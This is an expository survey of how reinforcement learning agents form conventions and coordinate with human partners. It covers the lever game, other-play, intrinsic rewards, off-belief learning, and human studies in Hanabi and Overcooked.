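# Reinforcement learning agents as human teammates: intrinsic rewards, learned conventions and how to test them

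## Conventions, self-play and intrinsic rewards

A reinforcement learning agent is a computer program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. When several agents train together on a shared task, they settle on habits that let them coordinate without discussion. Coordination can suffer when a person replaces one of them, because the person did not train with the others and may have different habits. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in games, including the card game Hanabi, the cooking game Overcooked and a video-game version of capture the flag. Some have also added a bonus to the reward during training, for example for influencing a partner or for keeping a person's options open.

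Training works in much the same way across this research. At each step, every agent receives an observation, which may cover only part of the situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward. In a fully cooperative task, the whole team gets the same reward, called the task reward. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on its observations so far, usually by assigning a probability to each action. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm adjusts the policies so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The algorithm tries to raise the expected return, J = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], which is the sum of the rewards in a round, averaged over rounds, with a discount factor γ that counts later rewards for less. J does not measure how the team gets its reward. If two ways of working together score equally well, training does not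 favor either, and chance in the early rounds determines which one the team learns.

### What a convention is

The standard account of conventions comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) deals with situations in which people have several ways to coordinate for mutual benefit. The usual example is driving. Americans drive on the right, and the left would work just as well if everyone used it, but a driver who switches alone will cause a collision. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) reduces the problem to a game with two players and two options, in which both players get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not.

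The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's definition. A regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if (1) everyone conforms to it; (2) everyone expects the others to conform; (3) everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions; (4) everyone prefers that all conform, provided at least all but one do; and (5) everyone would have the same preference about some other, incompatible regularity if people were following that one instead. These conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. A convention is arbitrary because there is an alternative, and it persists because people prefer to conform when others do.

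Common knowledge is a demanding condition for a trained neural network to meet, and philosophers have doubted that even people need it for a convention to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ken Binmore and Richard Moore as critics of the condition. It also describes Tyler Burge's example of an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional because the arbitrariness lies in the situation and in historical accident, whatever the speakers believe. His account applies fairly easily to machines. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, call a team's joint policy a convention and reserve "equilibrium convention" for cases where neither partner could score more by changing alone.

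A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works because the partners expect each other to follow it. A trained agent "expects" this only in the sense that training has fitted its policy to a partner that behaves in a certain way.

The task itself, rather than convention, determines much of what an agent learns. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, separate behaviour that the rules of a task force on any competent team from behaviour that a particular team happens to have settled on. In their example, two players each pull one of four arms and score only if they pull the same one. If only one arm gives a reward, every pair ends up pulling it. A convention can form only when two arms give equal rewards and each pair has to settle on one. Some visible differences between teams also hardly matter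 for working together. Sarkar and colleagues describe two teams of cooks in Overcooked who divide the work identically but walk different routes around the kitchen, and a cook can switch teams without causing problems. A switch may fail, however, if an agent is used to receiving onions from the right and its new partner brings them from the left.

### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduced the problem to a simple game. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward; otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. The players share no labels for the nine levers, so they cannot agree beforehand on a particular one, such as the third from the left.

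Two agents that learn the game together soon settle on one of the levers that pay 1, and from then on they earn 1 every time, the most the game allows. Another pair trained separately in the same way also earns 1 every time, but its lever is equally likely to be any of the nine. If we pair one agent from each, the chance that both learned the same lever is 9 × (1/9) × (1/9) = 1/9, so the expected payment falls from 1 to about 0.11. This is an average over pairings. Because trained agents keep choosing the same lever, about one mixed pair in nine matches every time and the rest never do. Two strangers who both look for a lever they can identify without labels will choose the one that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that differs from all the others, and they will earn 0.9.

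Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random seeds. Agents trained in the ordinary way scored 1.0 with their own partners but failed with agents from other runs. Agents trained with other-play, which randomly relabels the interchangeable levers during training, scored 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

Self-play trains an agent with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it, looking for the pair of policies that maximises J(π₁, π₂). Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs to see whether their conventions are compatible. For runs A and B, the cross-play score is the average of J(A₁, B₂) and J(B₁, A₂), so each run fills each role once. Zero-shot coordination is working with a partner never met in training, with no practice together. In Hu and colleagues' strict version, the designers of different agents may agree beforehand on a general training method but cannot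 coordinate on the strategies it produces.

The odd lever is the safe choice with a stranger, but how safe depends on how likely the stranger is to pull it too. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent trained to do well with many self-play agents would pick at random among the levers that pay 1. It would avoid the odd lever because none of those partners ever pulls it, so pulling it earns nothing.

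| Own choice | Partner from the same training run | Self-play agent from another run | Stranger who looks for the odd lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lever that pays 1 | 1 | about 0.11 on average | 0 |
| The lever that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the stranger pulls the odd lever with probability q and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine, the odd lever has an expected reward of 0.9q and each of the others has (1 − q)/9. These are equal when q is about 0.11, so a player needs only slight confidence that the stranger will pull the odd lever for it to be the better choice.

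People supply that confidence less reliably than one might expect. Economists have long studied nearly the same game, which goes back to Thomas Schelling's work of 1960. It uses cards instead of levers, with several indistinguishable cards worth 10 and one worth 9. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) recounts two earlier experiments by Bardsley and colleagues with four tens and a nine. In Amsterdam, large majorities chose the nine. In Nottingham, people chose every option about equally often, and with partners who choose that way, a ten is worth 2.0 on average and the nine only 1.8. Bardsley and colleagues suspected that other games in the Amsterdam session had prompted people to look for the odd one out. In a later laboratory study, *Testing team reasoning* (2022), Thom, Afzal and Gold had people play a series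 of such games with a friend or a stranger. They classed 46.4% of the strangers, but only 20.6% of the friends, as following the strategy that is best for the pair as a whole, which in the game of tens and a nine means choosing the nine. The classification was not part of the original design, so the figures are only suggestive. Thom, Afzal and Gold guess that friends tried to predict each other from what they knew of each other.

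People also coordinate using cues that the lever game deliberately leaves out. If two people have to meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place, they use landmarks and shared habits to choose one. Real levers have positions and colours, and a person may well choose the leftmost or the red one. A method that coordinates perfectly among unlabelled options can therefore still miss the option that a human partner finds obvious.

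Labels don't solve the problem either, at least for present language models. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of a small game. One player sees a cat or a dog, and the other has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can switch on a light as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to show the other player the animal, which guarantees a net 5. In one failed round, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for a cat and GPT-5.2 used it for a dog, and each model's written reasoning called its choice the usual or natural one. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average. Results for newer models were mixed. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to show the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than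 GPT-5.2. None of these models learned the game by reinforcement learning, so self-play on the task cannot be the only source of incompatible conventions.

Hu and colleagues treat cross-play as an easy proxy for testing with people, because a training method whose own agents cannot work with one another is unlikely to produce agents that work with humans. That seems right about training methods, but cross-play is less informative about any single agent. If two cars learned to drive through self-play, one might keep to the left and the other to the right. They would do terribly in cross-play, but the one that keeps to the right would still work well with American drivers.

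### Adding an intrinsic reward

Designers who want different conventions can change the reward. An intrinsic reward is an extra training reward for some property of behaviour, and its general form is

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

where β is a number that sets how much the extra part counts. With β at zero the agent learns from the task alone.

Suppose each agent in the lever game gets a bonus of 1, weighted by β, whenever it pulls the one lever unlike the others. Two agents that both pull the odd lever get 0.9 + β each, against 1 for matching at any other lever, so the odd lever becomes the pair's best option once β exceeds 0.1. If β exceeds 1, an agent does best to pull the odd lever whatever its partner does, so the task no longer affects its choice. A bonus that was the same at all ten levers would leave the choice among the other nine as arbitrary as before, however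 large β became. An intrinsic reward therefore helps agents coordinate with strangers only if it favours conventions that strangers are likely to share, and an appealing name for the reward doesn't show that it does.

Researchers have tested several kinds of intrinsic reward in experiments. Influence rewards reinforce actions that change what an agent's partner does. Expectation rewards reinforce behavior that the agent's partners would predict. Concern rewards give an agent a share in its partner's score. Empowerment rewards reinforce actions that keep many possible outcomes within a person's reach. In Capture the Flag, agents learned from internal rewards for events in the game, and an evolutionary process tuned how much each event counted.

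Other-play changes agents' behaviour by altering the training partner and leaving the reward unchanged. It leads agents to the same odd lever as the bonus in the example above, so an observer who saw only the trained agents could not tell which method had been used. The two methods can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Sarkar and colleagues add a weighted term to the task return that looks much like an intrinsic reward, but its purpose is to make a set of agents differ from one another, so that another agent can learn from a wider range of partners. If an experimenter introduces a bonus and a new set of partners together and people then score better, the result does not show that the bonus helped.

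### Help or hinder, compared with what

When an agent has learned a convention with other agents and a person then takes a partner's place, does the convention raise or lower what the pair achieves? Does adding an intrinsic reward to the agent's training change the answer if the training partners stay the same?

Whether a convention raises or lowers a team's score can depend on the comparison. If a person serves 4 dishes alone, 10 with another person and 7 with the trained agent, the agent is useful to someone who would otherwise cook alone but a poor substitute for a second cook. Neither comparison isolates the convention's effect, since the shortfall might come from slow chopping or bad navigation. Measuring that effect requires an equally skilled agent without the convention. If the person serves 9 dishes with that agent, the convention lowers the score by about 2 dishes; if the person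 serves 5, it raises the score by about 2. Equal skill is hard to arrange because the obvious measure of skill, the self-play score, can be higher for agents with conventions that only their own partners share. In the lever game, the agent that strangers can work with has the lower self-play score, 0.9 against 1.

Conventions also differ in how quickly people can learn them. If an agent always pulls the same lever and its human partner can see which one, the partner will match it from the second round on. A convention may be confusing at first but easy to learn, while another is still confusing after an hour of play, and a one-round test would not show the difference.

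## Hanabi: hints that machines understand and people do not

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They may not talk freely about the cards, so they rely on hints whose meaning depends partly on convention. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI. Researchers have since used it to find out whether people can work with conventions that agents learned among themselves.

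### What a hint means

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and gets a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25. In the two-player game each player holds five cards.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A played card goes on the stack for its colour if it is the next in order. Otherwise it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint, and regains one by discarding a card or finishing a stack.

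The game ends when the team finishes all five stacks, loses its third life or runs through the deck. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero. Many researchers let such a team keep its points instead, so scores from different experiments are not always comparable.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. It usually takes two hints to tell a player both the colour and the rank of a card, and there are 25 cards to play, so players have to infer more from a hint than its literal content.

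Suppose the red stack has reached 2, and Ana sees that Ben's newest card, his only red one, is a red 3. She tells him, "Your newest card is red." The hint itself tells Ben only that this card is red and his other four are not, so it could be a red 5. But he reasons that Ana probably wouldn't use a hint token on a card he couldn't play, so he plays it, and the team scores a point for one hint instead of two. This works only if both players take a hint to mean "play this card". Some players also use hints to protect valuable cards. If Ana had pointed out a red 5 so that Ben would keep it, and Ben had played it, the team would have lost a life and the only red 5 in the deck.

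According to Bard and colleagues, even beginners start to signal playable cards in their first game. Experienced players also use a move called the finesse, which needs at least three players. For example, Ana tells Carl that one of his cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which he can't play yet because nobody has played the red 1, but Carl will assume it is the white 2, which is playable. Ben can see Carl's hand and realises that Carl is about to make a mistake. The only sensible reason for Ana's hint is that Ben holds the red 1, probably as his newest card. Ben plays that card, which makes Carl's red 2 playable, so one hint gets two cards played.

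A player who has never heard of the finesse could still work it out by asking why a partner would give such an odd hint. People could learn the convention used by HatBot, a hand-written program for five players, but would never guess it. HatBot picks a recommended move for each of the other players, turns the recommendations into numbers and encodes their sum in its choice of hint. Each partner can see the other hands, so they can work out the other players' recommendations and subtract them from the total to find their own. A program with a related code averaged 24.89 out of 25 in five-player games, the best result that Bard and colleagues report for any number of players. The most effective conventions in Hanabi may therefore be among the hardest for a stranger to guess.

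### Strong teams that cannot mix

Bard and colleagues compared such hand-written programs with agents that learned the game by reinforcement learning. In two-player self-play, their best Rainbow agent averaged 20.64 points after 100 million training turns. Their actor-critic agent, which chooses moves with a network that retains information from earlier turns, averaged 22.73 after 20 billion. A third agent, which explicitly tracked what both players could know, averaged 23.92, slightly above the 22.99 of SmartBot, the best hand-written program for two players.

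Bard and colleagues then took ten of the best actor-critic agents, each from a separate training run, added the best Rainbow agent, and had every pair play 1,000 games. Each agent scored 20 or more with a copy of itself. Scores fell sharply when different agents played together, and some agents scored almost nothing with any partner except their own copy. Four-player teams showed the same pattern. A game counted as zero if the team lost all its lives, and Bard and colleagues say this rule considerably affects the scores of mixed teams. Even so, an average near zero means that the team lost all its lives in almost every game.

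The agents' habits explain why. In one actor-critic team, a colour hint made the partner more likely to discard its fourth card. The partner did so after 37 to 45% of colour hints, depending on the colour, but on only about 10% of turns overall. In another team, agents used the choice of colour to show their partner which card to play. If an agent from the second team gives a colour hint to an agent from the first, it may intend its partner to play one card, but the partner may discard a different one.

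Separate Rainbow runs, by contrast, learned nearly the same strategy, in which a rank hint usually meant that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect this happened because the agents remembered only the last action and because their early failures left every run learning from much the same starting point. Agents can therefore agree across runs because they have little room to differ, and this agreement doesn't show whether people would agree with them. Hand-written programs can be just as dependent on partners like themselves. When the researchers tried to pair SmartBot with the actor-critic agents, SmartBot kept crashing because its partners made moves that its rules treated as impossible.

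### Other-play: shuffling the colours

Other-play, the training method from the lever game, removes some of these private codes. Hu and colleagues' application of it to Hanabi relies on the five colours being interchangeable. Swapping all the red cards with the blue ones, for example, would not change the game. Ranks are not interchangeable, because players have to lay them down in order.

Before each training game, the program randomly relabels the colours for each agent separately, so one agent's red may be the other's green. The cards and scoring stay the same, and the agents still learn from the score, but a code that depends on particular colours stops working. If an agent tries to use red hints for "play your second card" and blue hints for "discard your first", its partner sees each hint in a different colour from one game to the next, so neither agent can learn what the colours stand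 for. A rule such as "play the card that the hint points out" works under every relabelling, so the agents can still learn it.

In symbols, other-play replaces the self-play objective J(π₁, π₂) with

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its colours changed accordingly.

Hu and colleagues added other-play to a strong self-play method called the Simplified Action Decoder. They also tried training the network on an extra task, predicting whether each card in the agent's own hand is playable, safe to discard or still unknown. They trained twelve agents for every combination, using three seeds for each of four network designs.

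| Training method | Average score with its own partner | Average score with other agents trained by the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the lever game, agents had to accept a lower self-play score to coordinate with strangers. In Hanabi, the self-play score barely fell, presumably because the game has many good conventions that don't depend on particular colours. Card prediction alone improved cross-play more than other-play alone did. Hu and colleagues think that predicting cards encourages agents to act on what they know about their own cards.

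Other-play can't remove a private code that treats all colours alike. One agent trained this way used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours doesn't change that rule, and no human partner would expect it. Agents with larger networks differed in this way more often, while those with the simplest network design worked together almost perfectly.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a published self-play bot, without being told anything about either. Two different people played each deck, one with each bot, so that an unlucky deal would affect both bots. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, and the other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, with two ties. These averages include points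 from games in which the team lost all three lives, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. The published rules score such games as zero, so the self-play bot could not have averaged more than 3.75 under them.

For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average score of 17 for pairs of people on the website hanab.live, and 15 as the best average a rule-based agent had reached with people. The other-play bot scored in a similar range, although these figures come from different players and possibly different scoring methods.

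The trial is small, with one game per person per bot, but the difference is large. It also shows that a bot can have a high cross-play score and still play poorly with people. The self-play bot averaged 20.99 with agents trained the same way from other seeds, only about a point below the cross-play average for other-play with card prediction. Yet people scored 6.6 points less with the self-play bot than with the other-play bot. Separate self-play runs had produced largely the same conventions, but those conventions were no use to human partners.

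### People can dislike a partner they score well with

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked 29 people what they thought of their AI partners, which the club members' scores don't measure. Most of the 29 considered themselves experienced players. After a practice game, each person played three games with the other-play agent and three with SmartBot, without knowing which was which. The researchers balanced the order, so about half of the group should have met each agent first. The participants filled in a questionnaire after every game and compared the two partners at the end.

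The researchers expected other-play to win on both counts, since its training prepares an agent for unfamiliar partners and SmartBot's rules do not. They found no significant difference in score (p = 0.709), though an experiment of this size can't prove that the two agents are equally good. Participants clearly preferred SmartBot on almost every question about trust, teamwork and understanding. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, they found the learned agent unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well.

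In the questionnaires, people's ratings of how well the team was playing rose slightly with the score (r ≈ 0.28), but their ratings of the agent's own play did not rise significantly. This suggests that people liked or disliked a partner mostly for reasons other than the score.

One plausible explanation is that players recognised what SmartBot was doing. Its programmer built common human conventions into its rules, so a hint from SmartBot often means what a person would take it to mean. That would also explain why people coped with a program that assumes its partner follows exactly the same rules. The experiment can't confirm this, because SmartBot and the other-play agent differ in much more than their conventions.

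The experiment also didn't include games with a human partner, so it is hard to say how badly people rated the learned agent in absolute terms. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), a later study that developed questionnaires for rating this kind of cooperation, did include them. In that study, 94 people played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a Rainbow agent. The Rainbow agent had learned the game by playing with Piers, whose rules came from human play, so its training partner was closer to a person than a copy of itself would have been.

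### Building conventions up from literal hints

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues published in 2021, goes further than other-play, which removes codes that depend on arbitrary labels but leaves agents free to invent any others. Off-belief learning starts with the literal meaning of hints and builds conventions from there.

It does this in levels. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes the first level as roughly the best play possible using only the information in the game, without inferring anything from a partner's choices. At each later level, the agent learns to play with a partner from the level below.

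In the example with the red 3, a first-level Ben who hears that his newest card is red learns only its color, and doesn't consider why Ana told him. Ana will usually have to tell him the rank as well to get him to play it, so a good first-level player gives hints that are useful when taken literally. A second-level Ben assumes that his partner plays like this. If such partners tend to give hints about cards that matter, he can treat the hint as a sign that the card matters and act on less information. The third and fourth levels can each build on the level below.

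Agents trained this way do develop conventions, but these have a common starting point and depend less on chance than those of ordinary self-play. The 2025 team found that first-level off-belief agents averaged 21.27 points with copies of themselves and 21.17 with agents from other training runs. Fourth-level agents averaged 24.17 and 23.93. The higher levels therefore added almost three points, and agents still played nearly as well with partners from other runs as with copies of themselves.

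Any-Play, which Lucas and Allen published in 2022, is the method here that uses an intrinsic reward. It adds a reward for diversity in how agents play to the game score, so that an agent sees many ways of playing during training and can cope with whatever a new partner does. Siu and colleagues compare it to fictitious co-play, in which an agent trains with a population of partners. The reward helps people only if the added variety covers the ways that people play.

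### What 241 people thought

The 2025 team ran a much larger experiment to find out which properties of an agent predict what people think of it. It used eight agents: other-play and Any-Play agents with the card-prediction task, off-belief agents of levels one, two and four, the rule-based SmartBot and HolmesBot, and a bot that made random moves. Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing what either agent was, and the first game with each didn't count. People then rated the agent on teamwork, trust, predictability and whether they and the agent understood each other's intentions. The analysis covers 241 people. Many had never played Hanabi, and 93 rated their familiarity with it at 4 or higher out of 7.

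The researchers had also measured how well each agent played with other machines. The last score column below gives each agent's average score with a varied pool of agents produced by other methods.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | Same method, another run | Other methods | Teamwork ratings from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 | among the highest |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 14.8 | among the highest |
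| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 | among the highest |
| Other-play | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 | low |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 | low |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | – | 10.4 | similar to other-play |

The Other-Play and Any-Play agents performed best with unfamiliar machines, but people rated them poorly and scored lower with them than with the off-belief agents. People can therefore like learned agents as partners, which the 2021 experiment had left open.

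The choice of machines may partly explain this reversal. The pool included several agents built on the Simplified Action Decoder, the self-play method that other-play builds on, so an agent could get a high average score by working well with similarly trained agents. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the pool and that a different selection might have produced a different result. Before using cross-play in place of human tests, researchers would have to show that the machines in the pool resemble people in the relevant ways.

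The result for SmartBot is harder to interpret. In 2021, people clearly preferred it to other-play. In 2025, participants rated the two similarly, though the researchers describe this as largely in line with the earlier finding. Most of the earlier participants were experienced, while many of the later ones were new to the game. If SmartBot's appeal comes from conventions that regular players know, beginners would have less reason to like it. This is a guess, but the researchers could check it by comparing the ratings of experienced players and beginners.

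People tended to give higher ratings to agents they scored well with, but the correlation was weak, at 0.35 across all the agents and 0.20 without the random bot. Siu and colleagues emphasise that some measurements taken entirely among machines predicted the ratings better, but that depends on which agents are included. An agent's self-play score correlated with the ratings more strongly than the human–AI score did when the random bot was included (0.45 against 0.35), but less strongly when it was left out (0.17 against 0.20). The experiment also has hundreds of ratings but only eight agents, each with just one average self-play score. Because the agents differ in dozens of ways, the results can't show which difference people cared about.

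People could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable, and these presses are the best evidence about what bothered them. Of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, 43% came after it played one that its information already showed would not fit. Of the presses that followed a discard, 13% came after it discarded a card that its information showed was playable. Such moves look like mistakes, and people had good reason to object to them, but they don't explain the ratings very well. Siu and colleagues suggest that other-play and Any-Play may have been rated lower because they played known misfits relatively often, but when playing with other machines they did so on about 1.2% of turns, compared with 0.8 to 1.0% for the off-belief agents.

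The researchers also measured how much one player's move reveals about the partner's next move, a quantity related to influence rewards. Any-Play and HolmesBot had the highest values, at 0.44 and 0.45, while the off-belief agents ranged from 0.16 to 0.33. Agents with intermediate values received the highest ratings. Siu and colleagues think Any-Play may rely on quick signals that its machine partners act on immediately but people can't follow. The pattern in the ratings is weak evidence because it comes from so few agents, but it doesn't support the idea that a closer link between partners' moves always improves teamwork.

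The experiment shows that an agent trained with a reward for variety can get excellent results with other machines and still be a partner that people don't like. It doesn't show whether the intrinsic reward made Any-Play worse for people, because it didn't have people play with the same agent trained without the reward.

### Agents that learn from human games

All the learned agents in that experiment had to find conventions that suit people without seeing people play. Agents can learn such conventions more directly from records of human games. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. The players followed the H-Group conventions, a large set of strategies that members of the site learn and combine in different ways.

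The researchers used these games to train human proxies, models that stand in for people in tests. They first trained a network to predict the move a person made in each situation. This copying works until the game reaches a situation that the recorded games don't cover, and then one bad move leads to another. In three-player games, the models lost all their lives, and so scored zero, between 66% and 76% of the time.

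To make the players more robust, Dizdarević and colleagues let them practise with copies of themselves, but held them close to the human moves they had learned. During this stage, training minimises

(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × D(human copy, new policy)

Here the self-play loss falls as the team scores better, and D measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the copied player, with zero meaning they are identical. With λ at 0, the player starts from human habits but the loss does not penalise abandoning them, while with λ at 1 the loss does not reward improving on them. Like an intrinsic reward, the second term adds a weighted preference to the task, in this case for the conventions in the human records. When the researchers removed this term, the players became weak, incompatible with human conventions, or both.

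The proxies play much better than the simple copies. The two-player proxies average 22.6 and 23.0 points when paired with themselves, 3 to 4 points more than before the practice, and all four proxies lose all their lives in well under 1% of games. They also remain fairly human-like. The two-player proxies' most probable move matches the human player's 63% of the time in games not used in training, slightly less often than the simple copies' does, and they give hints about as often as people do. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies with people, so how well they represent human partners remains uncertain.

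The challenge is to build an agent that plays well with these proxies. Entrants may study 3,079 of the human games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. The organisers withhold the remaining games and the proxies. Registered entrants can play with the proxies only through an online service, and they get a single run of 1,000 games. These restrictions make it difficult to tune an agent to the test. The organisers also tested several known methods and published the results as the first leaderboard.

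| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a copied player | released set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play held close to human play | released set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the H-Group conventions | none | 9.91 | 14.62 |
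| Copying alone | released set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| The proxies with each other | full set | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Off-belief learning came first in the two-player game without using any human games. People in the 2025 experiment, many of them beginners, had also liked it, so its success was not limited to one kind of partner. The challenge has no three-player result for it because the researchers had no trained three-player version. The best-response agent, which came second, learned by practising with an agent that imitated human play and treating that agent's moves as part of the environment.

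A person would have found other-play an inconsistent partner. Its average score with the proxies was 13.91, but its median was 19, so it often played well. Many failed games, which count as zero here, must have lowered the average.

A written description of the H-Group conventions helped DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, in two-player games, where its average score rose from 5.43 to 9.91. In three-player games the description made almost no difference, and the average rose only from 14.38 to 14.62. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each setting, so its scores are less certain than the others.

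The released human games helped less than one might expect. Self-play kept close to human play produced the strong proxies when it learned from the full set of more than 100,000 two-player games, but it averaged only 12.76 with the released set. The best-response agent improved from 19.41 to 22.59 when its practice partner had learned from the full set, which is close to the proxies' score with each other. A few thousand games seem to be enough for an agent to learn some human habits, but not to handle unusual situations.

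A second part of the challenge asks agents to predict the moves that people made in unseen games. Copying alone predicted these moves best among the agents limited to the released games, but scored worst when playing with the two-player proxies. Off-belief learning predicted human moves less accurately but was the best partner. To work with people, an agent evidently has to respond sensibly to what they do, which it can do without playing as they would.

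In 2022, Hu and other colleagues reported that an agent trained through self-play, with its play kept close to that of humans, achieved some of the best results with people in Hanabi. Siu and colleagues could not include it in their experiment because its developers had not released it, citing difficulties with the human data they had bought. They also point out that learning from records of games between people has a limit. Both players in these games start from a basic level of shared understanding, so the records probably contain little of what happens when a person loses trust in a partner and begins to play differently.

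## Overcooked: why agents trained with copies of themselves fail with human cooks

In Hanabi, a hint can have a meaning that only the agent's training partners understand. In the cooking game Overcooked, both players see the whole kitchen and neither has to send a message, yet agents trained through self-play do badly with human partners. Researchers disagree about why. The agents may have learned conventions that people don't share, or they may have met too few situations in training to cope when a person does something different.

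### Five kitchens

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* for research. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or use whatever is in front of them. The researchers usually scored teams over 400 steps.

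The five kitchens make coordination difficult in different ways. In Cramped Room, the cooks share a tight space and easily bump into each other. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, so cooks walking in opposite directions will meet head-on. Counter Circuit is a larger loop around a central counter, and passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them all the way round. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver the soup. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that they can't collide, but neither can serve a soup alone.

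### Practising with an imitation of a person

Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained in self-play with agents trained with a model of a human player. They also trained populations of three agents that played with one another. To build the human models, they recorded pairs of people playing each layout and dropped incomplete and very poor games, which left 12 to 17 games per layout. They trained one network to copy people's moves in half of these games and used it as the agent's practice partner. A second network, trained on the other half, stood in for a human in the tests.

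Training the agent with a competent human model from the start usually failed, because the agent learned to let the model do the cooking. The researchers therefore began with self-play in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, then gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the human model.

The self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves but far worse with the human proxy, where they struggled to match even the network that simply copied people. Some of that drop was unavoidable, since the proxy was a weaker cook than a second self-play agent. To allow for this, the researchers trained another agent directly with the proxy and used its score as a benchmark for how well a prepared partner could do. The self-play agents scored well below that benchmark, and the agents that had practised with the other human model came closer to it.

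The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five layouts with one kind of agent. The agents trained with a human model scored higher than both other kinds in three layouts and about as well as the better of those kinds in the other two. Across all layouts, they did significantly better than the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and those trained in small populations (p < 0.01).

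That result depends partly on which games are included. After looking at the data, Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in which people seemed to be testing the agent, for example by getting in its way, instead of trying to cook. With those games included, the advantage over the populations remains significant, but the advantage over self-play narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how well agents cook with people who are trying to cook. But people also test unfamiliar machines, and an agent in ordinary use would have to cope with that.

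The failures were often easy to see. In Coordination Ring, a self-play agent usually handled only one direction of travel for each part of the job. If a person came the other way, the agent kept walking into them until they gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot. A person might start filling the bottom pot while the agent stood waiting for them to deliver a soup from the top. In Cramped Room, agents carrying a soup always took the same path to the serving area, even when a person was standing in it.

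People learned to work around some of these habits, for instance by staying out of the top right corner of Cramped Room. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the differences between agents were smaller with people than with the proxy, which could not learn. A team can therefore score reasonably well because the person has done most of the adapting.

### Why a partner's mistakes cost more in cooperation

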